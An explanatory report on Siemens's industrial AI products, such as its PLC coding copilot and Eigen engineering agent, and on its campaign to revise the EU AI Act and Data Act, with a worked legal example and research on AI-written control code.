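# Siemens, industrial AI and the campaign to revise the EU's AI and data rules

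## Siemens, industrial AI and the two EU laws in dispute

Siemens AG is a German technology group based in Munich. It makes factory automation equipment and industrial software (its Digital Industries division), electrical and building technology (Smart Infrastructure) and trains and rail systems (Mobility), and it sells artificial intelligence for all these fields. It is also among the most prominent European companies asking the European Union to loosen two laws that affect that business: the AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, and the Data Act, which gives users of connected products rights to the data those products generate. In the financial year to September 2026, revenue was €83.4 billion, up 5.6% from the year before, according to Jornal Económico's *Lucro da Siemens cai 11,8% para 8.488 milhões de euros* (2026). Net income was €9.5 billion, according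 to EconoTimes' *Siemens Posts Record Industrial Profit, Sees 9% to 11% Revenue Growth* (2026), down 9% from a year in which the sale of the motor maker Innomotics had lifted profit. Siemens also holds a majority of the medical technology company Siemens Healthineers but plans to give a good half of that stake to its own shareholders in spring 2027, according to trend.at's *Siemens setzt sich nach Rekordjahr höhere Ziele* (2026). Siemens had about 318,000 employees in September 2025.

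Siemens' chief executive, Roland Busch, is a physicist who joined its corporate research department in 1994 and worked on fuel cells. He later ran the mass transit division, joined the managing board in 2011, served as chief technology officer and became chief executive in February 2021. Siemens' CV of him, *Roland Busch, Dr. rer. nat* (2024), also lists board seats at two large industry associations, the Federation of German Industries (BDI) and the electrical manufacturers' association ZVEI. Under Busch, Siemens has moved towards software. It bought Altair, which makes engineering simulation software, and Dotmatics, which makes laboratory software, and in November 2025 it set a goal of doubling its digital revenue by 2030. Presenting the 2026 results, Busch described industrial AI as the key to growing faster than the company's markets.

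### Industrial AI

People use industrial AI to design, program, run or maintain machines, factories, buildings, power grids and trains. While chatbots learn mostly from text, industrial systems work on readings such as temperature, pressure, speed and position, and on drawings, 3D models and the code that controls machines. Little of this material is public. Machine makers and the factories that run their machines hold it, and anyone who wants to train a model on it has to get it from them, so a law about data matters a great deal to a company that sells industrial AI.

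The same vibration may be a sign of a failing bearing in one machine and normal in another, so data alone is of limited use. Siemens describes its industrial AI as built on "domain know-how", meaning knowledge of particular machines and processes. The phrase is also a sales argument, since a general AI laboratory has much less of that knowledge.

Tolerance for error also differs. A programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that controls a machine or production line, runs the same instructions repeatedly, and engineers count on the same input giving the same result. A generative model can give different answers to the same request. That hardly matters in a draft email, but in a control program it can ruin a batch, stop a line or injure someone. So an engineer or a simulation usually checks the output before it reaches the machine, or the AI only gives advice. The possible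 harm still varies enormously within the field. EU law treats a model that forecasts when a cutting tool will wear out, where a mistake costs money, very differently from one that decides whether a hand is too near the blade, where a mistake can mean losing the hand.

### The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended it, especially for machinery, but the dispute began over the rules as first enacted.

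That original text (*EU AI Act*, 2024, in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation) bans a short list of practices, including social scoring and, except for medical or safety reasons, inferring workers' emotions. Companies must meet detailed requirements before they can sell high-risk systems. Some other systems carry transparency duties. The rest carry almost no duties, though companies must make sure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

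An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is to have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, from biometrics to the courts. Two of the listed categories are relevant to Siemens's markets: safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, and systems that allocate tasks to workers based on their behaviour or monitor their performance. A provider can avoid this classification by documenting that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, unless the system profiles people.

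An AI system can also count as high-risk under product safety law if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and that product must need a safety assessment by an outside body before sale. Machinery, lifts and medical devices are in Section A of Annex I, where the high-risk requirements apply directly. Rail is in Section B, where only a few of the Act's articles apply. In 2024, trains therefore already had roughly the treatment that machine makers later wanted for their own products.

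The Annex I entry for machinery names a directive of 2006, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, repeals and replaces. For most machines the maker may carry out the safety assessment itself. The regulation makes an outside assessment compulsory for six categories, which appear in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law. Alongside vehicle servicing lifts and cartridge-operated tools, the list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machinery with such systems built in. One design decision, to let a learning system perform a safety function, thus brings in the outside assessor under machinery law and the high-risk duties under the AI Act. (Whether "self-evolving" covers a model that engineers train once and then freeze is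 not obvious from the wording.)

The overlap therefore covered some industrial AI, but not all of it. Its extent depended on the term "safety component", which the AI Act defined broadly as a component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Software that merely smooths the movement of a vehicle servicing lift has no safety function, but it met the definition if a malfunction could drop the car. It was then also high-risk, because such lifts always need an outside assessment. The 2026 amendment narrowed this definition.

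Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. It must:

- manage risks over the system's whole life, and use training data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible;
- write technical documentation and instructions, and build in automatic logs;
- make human oversight possible, including a way to halt the system safely;
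- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- run a quality management system, put the product through a conformity assessment (the formal check against the requirements) and affix the CE mark.

The drafters tried to limit duplication. For products in Section A, the assessment that product law already requires also covers the AI, and a single technical file serves both laws. But the maker still had to meet the AI requirements on top of the machinery ones.

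Under the original timetable, the bans applied from 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. High-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the Annex III uses and a year later for AI in Annex I products.

### The Data Act

Modern machines constantly generate data about their own operation, which often only the manufacturer can read. The European Union's *Data Act* (2023), Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, treats such data as the result of actions by at least two parties, the manufacturer and the user, and gives the user rights of access instead of giving either party ownership. It has applied since 12 September 2025, with some exceptions, according to data-act-law.eu's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854 Data Act*. The main exception is the duty to design products so that users can access the data by default, which applies to products placed on the market after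 12 September 2026.

The user may be a consumer or a company, and may own or rent the product. If the user cannot access the data directly, the data holder, often the manufacturer, must supply them on request, free of charge and without undue delay. The data must be of the same quality that the data holder gets and, where feasible, supplied in real time. The user can also have the data sent to a third party, but not to a very large platform that the EU has designated as a "gatekeeper". The right covers raw readings, readings processed just enough to be usable, and the metadata needed to interpret both. It does not cover conclusions that the manufacturer draws from the readings with its own complex algorithms, so much of the output of an industrial AI system is excluded.

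Article 4(13) may matter more to AI developers. It allows a data holder to use non-personal data from the product only under a contract with the user. Before the Data Act, a manufacturer that had the technical means to collect the data could often use it without such a contract. Now it has to ask each customer for permission or include the permission in its sales contracts.

Users keep their rights even when the data include trade secrets. The data holder must first identify which data are secret and agree protective measures with the recipient, such as confidentiality agreements or strict access protocols. If they cannot agree, or the recipient breaks the agreement, the data holder may withhold the secret data or suspend sharing them. It may refuse outright despite such measures only in exceptional circumstances, case by case, if it can show that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious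 economic damage. It must give its reasons in writing and notify the authority, and the other side can complain to that authority, go to a dispute settlement body or sue. Separately, the user and data holder may agree to restrict sharing that would undermine a product's legal security requirements and seriously endanger people.

The Act also regulates cloud services, including industrial software that runs in a provider's data centre. Providers must let customers move their data and applications to a competitor or back to their own computers, and from 12 January 2027 they may no longer charge for the switch. The data customers can move exclude the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property.

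### One machine under both laws

Suppose a company builds a milling machine that uses a camera and a machine-learning model to stop the spindle when a hand comes too close. The machine also records vibration, temperature and spindle load, which the builder uses for a separately sold maintenance service. A factory buys the machine but wants a rival firm to maintain it. Suppose also that the builder is too big for the Data Act's small-enterprise exemption, and that both laws apply as enacted, with all their deadlines past.

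The camera system is high-risk because it is a safety component and its learning model makes an outside assessment compulsory. The builder sells it under its own name, so the builder is the provider. It would still be the provider if it had bought the system from a supplier such as Siemens. The supplier would then have to give the builder, under a written agreement, the information and technical access it needs to comply. The builder must work out what might make the system fail (gloves, poor light, coolant on the lens), train and test it on data that reflect those conditions, and submit the machine and its single technical file to a notified body, an officially approved testing organisation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. If the builder later makes a change to the model that was not anticipated in the original assessment and that affects compliance, the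 machine needs a new assessment.

Under the AI Act, the factory is a deployer. Before switching the system on, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system has become dangerous, it must stop using the system and tell the builder and the authorities. The maintenance firm has no duties under the AI Act as long as it does not alter the camera system. If it substantially modifies the system, it becomes the provider and takes on the builder's obligations.

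Different rules apply to the data. Before the sale, the seller must tell the factory what data the machine generates and how to get them. If the factory asks the builder to send the readings to the maintenance firm, the builder must do so, and it cannot refuse merely because the firm competes with its own service business. The factory pays nothing for this. The builder may charge the maintenance firm a reasonable price with a margin, or no more than the cost of supplying the data if the firm is a small or medium-sized independent company. The builder may withhold the remaining tool life calculated by its own algorithm. Camera images that show identifiable workers are personal data, so the builder needs a valid legal basis under EU data protection law to pass them on.

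The maintenance firm may use the readings only for the purposes agreed with the factory, must delete them when it no longer needs them, and may not use them to develop a competing milling machine. It may compete on maintenance, and one stated aim of the Data Act is to make aftermarket services possible.

The camera system's logs probably fall under both laws. The AI Act requires the builder to make the machine record them, and the Data Act's description of product data includes data that embedded applications record about hardware status and malfunctions. If the logs can be retrieved from the machine, the factory can presumably request them too, subject to the trade-secret procedure.

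The builder needs a contract with the factory that allows each use it plans to make of the vibration readings, whether that is improving its own maintenance model or passing them to an AI supplier that is training a model on data from many customers' machines. The contract cannot take away the factory's right to send the same readings to the rival.

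## Siemens's AI products and plans, 2023 to 2026

### The Industrial Copilot

In 2023 Siemens and Microsoft announced a partnership to build generative AI assistants, or copilots, for the staff of industrial companies. According to a later summary in Business Recorder, the assistants would help people design products and organise production and maintenance. The partnership led to the Industrial Copilot, now a family of products that write code for engineers and help staff diagnose faults. By mid-2025 Siemens (2025) counted it as one of its 35 AI applications.

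The version for automation engineers works with TIA Portal, the software customers use to program Siemens controllers. Engineers often write code for these controllers in Structured Text, a language that resembles Pascal. With the Copilot, an engineer can describe the task in plain language ("start the second pump if the first has been off for five seconds") and get a draft program. The engineer then reads the draft, compiles it, corrects any errors and loads it onto the controller.

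The copilot's draft code may still not suit the plant. In *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, Kersting and Benndorf (2026) compared seven such systems. They credited Siemens's copilot with chat, code generation, compiling and deployment, but not with knowledge of the particular plant, such as its signal names and existing programs. The criterion favours their own work, since the two, who are at a Fraunhofer applied research institute, are developing an assistant for Mitsubishi controllers that has this knowledge. Their demonstration on a small machine that sorts metal discs by colour still shows why it matters. The list of signals was not enough for the model, and they also had to explain where the disc magazines stood and which way the belt ran.

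It is hard to establish how much time the Copilot saves. Kersting and Benndorf point out that the automation vendors' copilots lack controlled evaluation datasets, so outsiders have little to check the advertised gains against. Better evaluation is possible, and they cite a test of Spec2Control, a system that generates control logic from the function libraries of Siemens's competitor ABB. Across 65 cases, 98.6% of the connections it generated were correct.

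### How good is AI-written PLC code?

In *Training LLMs for Generating IEC 61131-3 Structured Text with Online Feedback* (2024), Siemens researchers Haag, Fuchs and colleagues reported results for an experimental model. Public training data contain very little Structured Text, so they had GPT-4 translate Python exercises into it and used the translations to train Phi-3, a fairly small Microsoft model. The model then wrote 15 answers to each request. A compiler rejected those that would not build, GPT-3.5 judged whether the others did what the request asked, and further training steered the model towards the accepted answers. After nine rounds, about 70% of its programs compiled, against 7% for the original model. Only about 39% both compiled and met the request, and this figure relies on GPT-4's reading of the code because the researchers did not run the programs.

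*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-generated PLC programs by running them. A PLC repeatedly reads its inputs, executes its program and updates its outputs, and each cycle is called a scan. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues gave eight general-purpose models 301 Structured Text tasks and compared each program's outputs with those of a reference program after every scan. On average, 84.9% of the programs compiled and 74.6% behaved correctly throughout. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 84.4% right. The models got 87% right when the reference program had 20 lines or fewer, and 49% when it had more than 80.

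One of the failures involved a shift register, a row of four bits in which each bit should take the old value of its neighbour. GPT-4o's program made the assignments in the wrong order, so a new value ran through all four bits at once. The program compiled, and a reset two scans later brought its outputs back into line with the reference. On a real machine, two wrong scans can move something that should have stayed still. Checking only the final outputs would miss errors like this one, and it would have missed 98 of 157 misbehaving programs from five of the models.

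These results suggest that an engineer who relies on the compiler to catch mistakes will miss many of them. They do not apply directly to Siemens's products, because the eight models did not include the newest ones, most of the tasks were small, and none of the models was tested in a real TIA Portal project.

Engineers also have to learn to use the tools. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a trial with programmers of industrial robots in which experience with AI mattered more for success than experience with robots. The paper concludes that AI agents are not a "plug-and-play solution" for raising productivity.

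### The Industrial Foundation Model

At the Hannover Messe trade fair on 31 March 2025, Siemens (2025) announced a more ambitious project, the Industrial Foundation Model. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Siemens is developing this one with Microsoft, on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It is meant to process 3D models, 2D drawings, technical specifications and other industrial data, and to make recommendations based on them. Automation World's *Siemens Bets Big on Industrial AI's Future* (2025) put the training data at 150 petabytes and gave two examples of intended uses: identifying the features that a machine tool has to cut, and speeding up the creation of technical drawings.

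Siemens argues for a separate model because existing AI handles text, images and audio well but complex diagrams, 3D models and time series poorly, according to Motion and Mechatronics' *Making AI Ready for Industry with an Industrial Foundation Model* (2025). A description in words loses most of the exact geometry in a 3D model and the timing in a vibration record. A hole in a 3D model has a position, a depth and a tolerance, and a shaft that is a tenth of a millimetre too thick may not fit it. A vibration record is a long series of numbers in which the timing matters as much as the values.

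Peter Koerte, Siemens's chief technology officer, goes further. He told Forsdick (2026), in *Can Europe’s industrial legacy give it an AI advantage?*, that large language models do not work in engineering and production because "words are much more imprecise". That is too sweeping, since PLC code is text and general models got about three-quarters of Chen and colleagues' tasks right. Siemens itself sells language-based assistants to engineers. The argument is much stronger for geometry and sensor readings, but even there a new model is only one possible remedy. According to TechCentral's *Siemens is battling Big Tech for AI supremacy in factories*, Google and Nvidia are betting that they can fine-tune their large general models for industrial work. Prometheus, a start-up founded by Jeff Bezos, is also building AI for engineering and manufacturing.

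The model was still in development in October 2026, eighteen months after the announcement. Koerte's estimate that it could shorten engineering cycles by up to 40% is therefore a forecast. Siemens's AI product page, *Industrial artificial intelligence*, presents the Copilot and newer products but does not mention the foundation model.

### The data alliance with machine builders

Siemens turned to machine builders for some of the training data. On 23 September 2025, at the EMO machine tool fair in Hanover, Siemens (2025) announced an alliance with the manufacturers Grob, Trumpf, Chiron, Renishaw and Heller, the Voith Group and the machine tool laboratory of RWTH Aachen University. The members plan to exchange anonymised engineering, manufacturing and machine data to develop AI models.

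The main planned use is writing NC programs, the instructions a machine tool follows to make a particular part. Siemens expects AI to write them faster and with fewer errors, leaving programmers more time for difficult jobs. The partners also want to predict failures on specific machines, adjust processes while they run and save energy. Busch called access to data from different manufacturers "the key". A model trained only on data from one builder's machines may learn patterns specific to those machines and perform poorly on others.

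Siemens did not specify in the announcement what each member would contribute or get in return, but Koerte has described the company's general terms for sharing data. Contributors get access to the model, can ask for new uses, and keep ownership of their data, which Siemens uses only for training. That last promise restricts Siemens less than it sounds, because a company that wants to sell the model gets most of the data's value from training. A machine builder also has to accept that its data may improve a tool its competitors use.

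Anonymising the data does not settle every legal question, because the Data Act's contract requirement also covers non-personal readings. Koerte expects companies to be hard to persuade because they have learned that their data are valuable. He does not expect companies such as BMW or AstraZeneca to put theirs on the internet, and is counting on customer relationships that go back decades.

### Nvidia and the AI-driven factory

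Microsoft supplies cloud computing for the foundation model, while Siemens's work with Nvidia focuses on simulation and factories. By spring 2025 Siemens had connected its product data software to Omniverse, Nvidia's platform for 3D simulation, and was using Nvidia's technology to analyse video in the Copilot for machine operators.

The two companies expanded their partnership at the CES technology show in January 2026. Nvidia is to provide computing infrastructure, AI models and simulation libraries, and Siemens is to provide industrial AI experts, hardware and software, according to Bloomberg Law's *Siemens and NVIDIA Partner to Build Industrial AI System* (2026). The companies call the result an operating system for industrial AI. Their plans include making all of Siemens's simulation software run on graphics processors and creating the first fully AI-driven manufacturing sites, starting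 in 2026.

Siemens's main launch at CES was the Digital Twin Composer, due for release in mid-2026. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a product, machine or factory. The Composer combines these copies with live data from the real equipment, so a company can test a change on screen before moving any machinery. Siemens says PepsiCo uses the software and that output at a Gatorade plant rose by 20% within three months.

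The AI-driven factory is less far along. In April 2026 Siemens and the robot maker Humanoid announced that they had brought Humanoid's HMND 01 robot, using Nvidia technology, to the factory floor (Siemens, 2026). *Siemens robot foundation models unpack component reels* (Daws, 2026) reported that in late November Siemens was still developing robots to unpack component deliveries and AI agents to schedule production. A digital twin would check each schedule before the factory used it.

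### The Eigen Engineering Agent

Siemens launched the Eigen Engineering Agent at Hannover Messe on 20 April 2026, and Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported the launch the same day. The early copilots mostly drafted code for an engineer to finish, but Eigen is meant to carry out whole tasks. It connects to TIA Portal and reads the project's data structures, program blocks, parameters and the relations between components. It can then write PLC code, build the screens from which operators run a machine, and configure devices. According to Siemens's launch announcement, the agent splits a task into steps, carries them out, checks the result against the project's requirements and tries again until the work is ready for an engineer to review.

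New staff can also use Eigen to find their way around an old or badly documented project. At one builder of car production lines, engineers could ask it for all the blocks that control a certain station. Siemens says the time they needed to settle in fell from weeks to days.

In June, at the VivaTech fair in Paris, Siemens added two functions to Eigen. The first can read electrical design files, flag inconsistencies and set up the devices in TIA Portal. Someone usually has to retype the device lists, because electrical engineers design a machine's wiring in one program and automation engineers write its control software in another. The second function can turn a plain-language description of a machine into a complete project that follows Siemens's template.

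Siemens advertises three gains: work done two to five times faster than by hand, engineering efficiency up by as much as 50%, and solution quality up by 80%. Neither announcement gives a method for these figures. The 50% could mean 50% more work in the same time or the same work in half the time. The 80% is meaningful only if solution quality is measured on a scale, and Siemens gave none. In April Siemens claimed a quality gain of "up to" 80%, but by June it had dropped the "up to".

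More than 100 companies in 19 countries took part in the pilot, including the Austrian plant builder Andritz Metals, the Chinese production line builder CASMT and the American firm Prism Systems. All three praised the product in the launch announcement, but Siemens quoted no measurements from them. The agent is now on general sale for recent versions of TIA Portal, with a free trial. Siemens advertises it as available to more than 600,000 TIA Portal users, which is the size of the potential market rather than the number of people using the agent.

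The self-checking is a sensible design, and experiments by Chen and colleagues give some idea of its potential. They had each model write its own tests and then five versions of the program. Their system repaired compilation errors where it could and kept the version that did best on the tests. This raised the share of correct programs from 74.6% to 83.3%. Such checks may not catch many of the remaining errors, because if a model misinterprets a request, both the program and the tests can contain the same mistake. Eigen has much more information about the project than those models did, so it may do better. Siemens did not explain at launch whether the agent runs its code in a simulation or only inspects it.

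The engineer's review therefore still matters for safety. It probably also affects how the AI Act applies, because an assistant that prepares code for a person to approve does not itself perform a safety function in the machine, unlike the camera system that stops a milling machine's spindle.

### Acquisitions and outside models

Siemens has also bought technology, paying about $15 billion for Altair and Dotmatics, including about $10 billion for Altair. Altair specialises in simulation, which an industrial AI company can use to test a model's proposals before they reach a machine and to generate training data for situations that rarely occur in practice, such as a serious fault.

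Siemens also uses AI models from other companies. Its Building X platform for managing buildings uses Amazon's AI services, including the Nova models. Its programmers use Claude Code, the coding agent from the American AI company Anthropic. *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (Mersch, Johns and colleagues, 2026), a paper with two Siemens co-authors, describes a five-month trial from November 2025 to March 2026 in which 500 Siemens software experts used Claude Code on about 20 industrial software projects.

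About 89% of responses rated the tool's contribution to efficiency as moderate or significant, and 92% expressed satisfaction, but only 51% reported high trust in its output. More responses were positive about the tool's ability to understand a large body of old code (73%) than about its ability to change that code (59%).

These results are self-reported, and the participants were volunteers. Mersch and colleagues sent six surveys to the 500 participants and received 405 responses in all, fewer than one in seven of those possible, and satisfied users may have been more likely to answer. They note that code-related tasks take up only 30–40% of the time in a software project. A vendor could advertise a 50% gain for a tool that halved the time spent on those tasks, but the whole project would be only 15–20% shorter. The trial covered Siemens's own software development, so it doesn't show which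 models run inside the products Siemens sells.

### The people in charge

Koerte has the broadest responsibility for AI below Busch. He sits on the managing board as chief technology officer and chief strategy officer. According to Siemens, he also took over the Smart Infrastructure division on 1 July 2026. Vasi Philomin, formerly Amazon's vice president for generative AI, has been head of data and AI since July 2025 and joined as one of Koerte's direct reports. Manu Parbhakar, also recruited from Amazon, leads a strategy and partnerships team in Silicon Valley.

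Board member Cedrik Neike runs Digital Industries, Siemens's factory business. According to Siemens, Rainer Brehm has headed a new Automation unit under Neike since 1 October 2026. Brehm was previously the division's technology chief and presented Eigen at its launch as a step towards "automating automation".

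## Calls to revise the rules, 2023 to autumn 2025

### The 2023 letter on foundation models

On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament approved a draft of the AI Act that put heavy duties on developers of foundation models, whatever the models were for. At the end of the month, Busch and Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens's supervisory board, signed an open letter against it, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The more than 150 signatories, most of them executives, included the three founders of the French AI company Mistral, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, and the heads of Siemens's competitors Schneider Electric and Dassault Systèmes.

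The signatories argued that the Parliament's version would burden developers with disproportionate costs and liability risks, drive innovative companies abroad and scare off investors. They said the result would be a "critical productivity gap" between Europe and the United States, but gave no figures for this or their other claims.

They did accept some regulation, and named three requirements that the EU should enforce: a duty of care in developing models, standard labelling of AI-generated content, and safety tests before a new model's release. They wanted the law itself to state only broad principles. An expert body at EU level would work out the details in dialogue with business and adapt them as the technology and its risks became clearer. Busch has taken a similar view of regulating new technologies in general. In a podcast that Bitkom, the German digital industry association, presents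 in *Wie gelingt digitale Transformation und welcher Führungsstil ist notwendig?*, he said he would rather follow the American model, regulating the minimum needed to prevent the biggest problems and tightening the rules later.

The final AI Act left many details to technical standards and codes of practice. The weakness of this approach is that companies don't know the details in advance, and by 2025 the main complaint from business was that the standards and codes were not ready.

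The letter had little to do with factories and did not mention machinery or machine data. Siemens at that time mainly used other companies' language models, and a user may gain from duties on the developer. Shin (2023), in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’*, quoted Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI ethics, as warning that without the Act the full weight of compliance would fall on developers and deployers. She probably meant companies that build products on someone else's model and cannot inspect how it was made. Georg Ringe, a law professor in Hamburg, was closer to the signatories and thought the Act erred on the side of caution. But he expected start-ups to suffer most, because the largest technology companies have "an armada of lawyers".

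### Siemens's entries in the German lobby register

A year later, on 28 June 2024, Siemens stated its own aims for both laws in the public register of organisations that lobby the German parliament and government. The AI Act was five weeks from entering into force, and Siemens wanted it implemented in an "innovation- and business-friendly" way, according to Lobbyregister's *Innovationsfreundliche Umsetzung des EU AI Act* (2024). It also wanted the Data Act itself changed to protect trade secrets comprehensively and improve conditions for voluntary, sector-specific data sharing.

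The core of the Data Act is a right that users can enforce against an unwilling manufacturer. Siemens's one-sentence entry leaves open whether better conditions for voluntary sharing would exist alongside that right or replace it. Siemens had not changed the wording by July 2025, when Lobbyregister's *Siemens AG* (2025) recorded 31 legislative interests, up from 22 the summer before. Siemens reported spending just under €1 million on this lobbying in the year to September 2024. The figure covers lobbying of German federal institutions, so it does not show the scale of the company's lobbying in Brussels.

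Siemens went further in its recommendations for Germany's 2025–2029 legislative period, the *10 Punkte-Plan „Industrie der Zukunft“*. The first of the ten points includes a moratorium on European rules that hold back innovation, such as the AI Act, the Data Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements.

### The July 2025 interview

Busch and Christian Klein, chief executive of the German business software company SAP, brought the dispute to a wider public in an interview with the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. Revill (2025) reported the interview for Reuters on 13 July in *Siemens and SAP call for EU to revise its AI regulations*. Busch called the AI Act a key reason Europe was lagging and said overlapping and sometimes contradictory rules were hampering progress. He called the Data Act "toxic" for developing digital business models.

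Busch mainly argued that Europe should reform its data rules before making the large investments in data centres that governments were then planning. Extra computing power, in his view, would be of little use to companies that could not use their data. He thought Europe's existing data was more valuable than computing power. "We are sitting on a treasure trove of data in Europe," he said, "but we are not yet able to tap into it." He repeated part of the argument on Bloomberg TV on 21 July. *Siemens CEO says Germany has big industrial data set for AI push* (Gallu and Crook, 2025) quoted him as saying that German companies of all sizes had "a massive amount of data".

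Klein agreed that data rules should come first, but he doubted the data centre plans for a different reason. He said SAP had not seen any customer's AI project held up by a lack of data centre capacity, according to osna.fm's *EU AI Rules Need a Reboot, Say Tech Giants*. He warned Europe against copying Stargate, the American programme to build huge data centres for large language models.

That is useful evidence about companies that use AI, but less useful for companies that want to train large models, which takes far more computing power. SAP's customers are mostly in the first group, while Siemens is in both. Siemens is developing its Industrial Foundation Model on Microsoft's cloud, so it can rent the capacity it needs but depends on an American supplier.

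Busch called the Data Act "toxic", but in the published accounts of the interview he asked for the data rules to be reformed, not repealed. He was most explicit about the AI Act, to which he wanted substantive revisions. Neither Reuters nor osna.fm reported him naming an article he wanted to change or a business model that the Data Act had prevented.

### A pause or a revision?

On 3 July, ten days before the Reuters report, the heads of dozens of European companies and associations published their "stop the clock" letter. heise online counted 46 of them in *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*, and the law firm Pinsent Masons counted 50. The signatories asked the Commission to suspend the AI Act for two years before its most important obligations took effect, including both the rules for general-purpose models and the high-risk duties. They argued that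 the rules were unclear and overlapping and that the guidelines and standards companies needed were still being written.

Siemens did not sign, but Siemens Energy did. Siemens Energy makes power plant and grid equipment and has been a separate company since Siemens spun it off in 2020. The other signatories included Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* also listed BNP Paribas, Philips and TotalEnergies.

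Busch told the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* that he had declined to sign an appeal for a delay because it did not go far enough. He saw no point in stopping the process only to bring in a stricter version of the same law later. He may not have meant the European letter of 3 July. Reuters described the appeal he rejected as coming from several companies, including Alphabet and Meta, while Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* mentioned both appeals in the same passage. If he did mean the European letter, his criticism was a little unfair. Its signatories wanted to use the two-year pause to consider simpler and more "innovation-friendly" rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). They differed from Busch mainly on whether changes to the law should be a condition of the pause or a hoped-for result of it.

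The Commission refused to "stop the clock", and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August as planned. Shortly before the refusal, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had indicated that she would decide by the end of August whether to postpone parts of the Act, though only if the code of practice for general-purpose models was late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to both the AI Act and the Data Act.

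Busch and Klein then signed a letter from chief executives, dated 4 August 2025, that asked for the Data Act to be postponed by two years and thoroughly revised. The request for a revision met Busch's objection to a mere delay. The letter was unlikely to succeed because the Act was due to apply from 12 September, which left the Parliament and the member states less than six weeks, in the middle of the summer break, to pass an amending law. The Act began to apply on schedule.

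Trade associations made more specific proposals. In a June 2025 paper, the electrical manufacturers' association ZVEI (2025) proposed repealing Chapters II and III of the Data Act, which contain the user's right to product data and the terms on which manufacturers must supply that data to others. ZVEI would keep duties to share data only where a market has failed or one side has much more power than the other. It also wanted to limit the rules on switching cloud provider to basic infrastructure such as rented servers and storage, which would exempt industrial software sold as an online service. It wanted separate rules for industrial AI in each sector instead of the AI Act's general ones.

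Siemens belongs to ZVEI and Busch sits on ZVEI's board, but an association's paper is a compromise among its members and doesn't prove what any one of them wanted in 2025. A year later, Siemens (2026) made the central demand under the company's own name, calling for the repeal of the mandatory transfer of product data. This would formally be a revision, since the Act's other parts would survive, but for a factory that wants its machine's readings sent to a rival maintenance firm, it would differ little from repealing the whole Act.

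### Do these laws explain Europe's lag?

Most provisions of the AI Act and the Data Act did not yet apply when Busch blamed the two laws in July 2025. Only the AI Act's bans and its requirement that companies ensure their staff understand AI were in force. Its rules for high-risk systems were at least a year away, or two years for machinery, and the Data Act was two months away. Any harm the laws had done to industrial AI must therefore have come almost entirely from companies preparing for the rules or acting early to avoid them.

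Such effects are plausible. A new machine can take years to develop, so a builder planning a model for late 2027 had to think about the high-risk duties in 2025. If it was considering an AI camera like the milling machine's, it could not know without finished standards how accurate the system had to be or what evidence the outside assessor would accept. A conventional light barrier, which stops the machine when something breaks a beam, avoids both questions. The builder might well choose the barrier, and nobody would record that it had decided against the AI system.

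But this explains only a small part of any lag. Few industrial AI systems perform safety functions, and most coding assistants and maintenance forecasts would not be classed as high-risk. Europe was also behind before either law existed. When the 2023 signatories subtitled their letter "Europe's chance to rejoin the technological avant-garde", implying that Europe had already fallen behind, the AI Act was still a draft and the EU had not yet adopted the Data Act.

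The timing is an even bigger problem for the argument about data. If the Data Act were what stopped companies from using industrial data, they should have been using it freely before the Act applied, when manufacturers could often use their machines' readings without the customer's agreement. Busch complained in July 2025, when the Act did not yet apply, that they were not. He may also have had other data rules in mind, such as data protection law, but that law covers only personal data, and most readings of temperature or spindle load are not personal.

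Koerte has given a simpler explanation, that companies are reluctant to part with valuable data. Changing the Data Act would not remove that reluctance, and the Act might help Siemens overcome it in some cases. A factory with machines from five builders can require each builder to send its machines' readings to a company the factory chooses, which could be Siemens. But Siemens is also a manufacturer and must share its own equipment's data on the same terms. It therefore stands to both gain and lose from the Act, but Busch spoke publicly only about the losses.

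German companies were divided over the Data Act. According to Bitkom's *Am Data Act scheiden sich die Geister* (2024), 49% saw it as an opportunity for their business in August 2024 and 40% as a risk. Half wanted more help in applying it, which suggests that uncertainty about the rules troubled even some of those who welcomed them. In a later Bitkom survey, 61% of companies with at least 20 employees made little or no use of the data available to them. A lack of skills, money or an obvious use for the data seems more likely to be the main reason than a law on sharing data, and 40% of the companies said they found it hard to develop new digital products or services.

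Other business groups disagree with Busch and Klein about computing power. DIHK, the umbrella organisation of the German chambers of commerce, lists computing capacity, energy and fibre networks, and above all electricity prices, as central to the digital economy. It says expensive electricity and slow permits for new power lines are holding back innovation. Many of its members would have to pay those prices, so it has its own interests here, as Siemens and SAP do.

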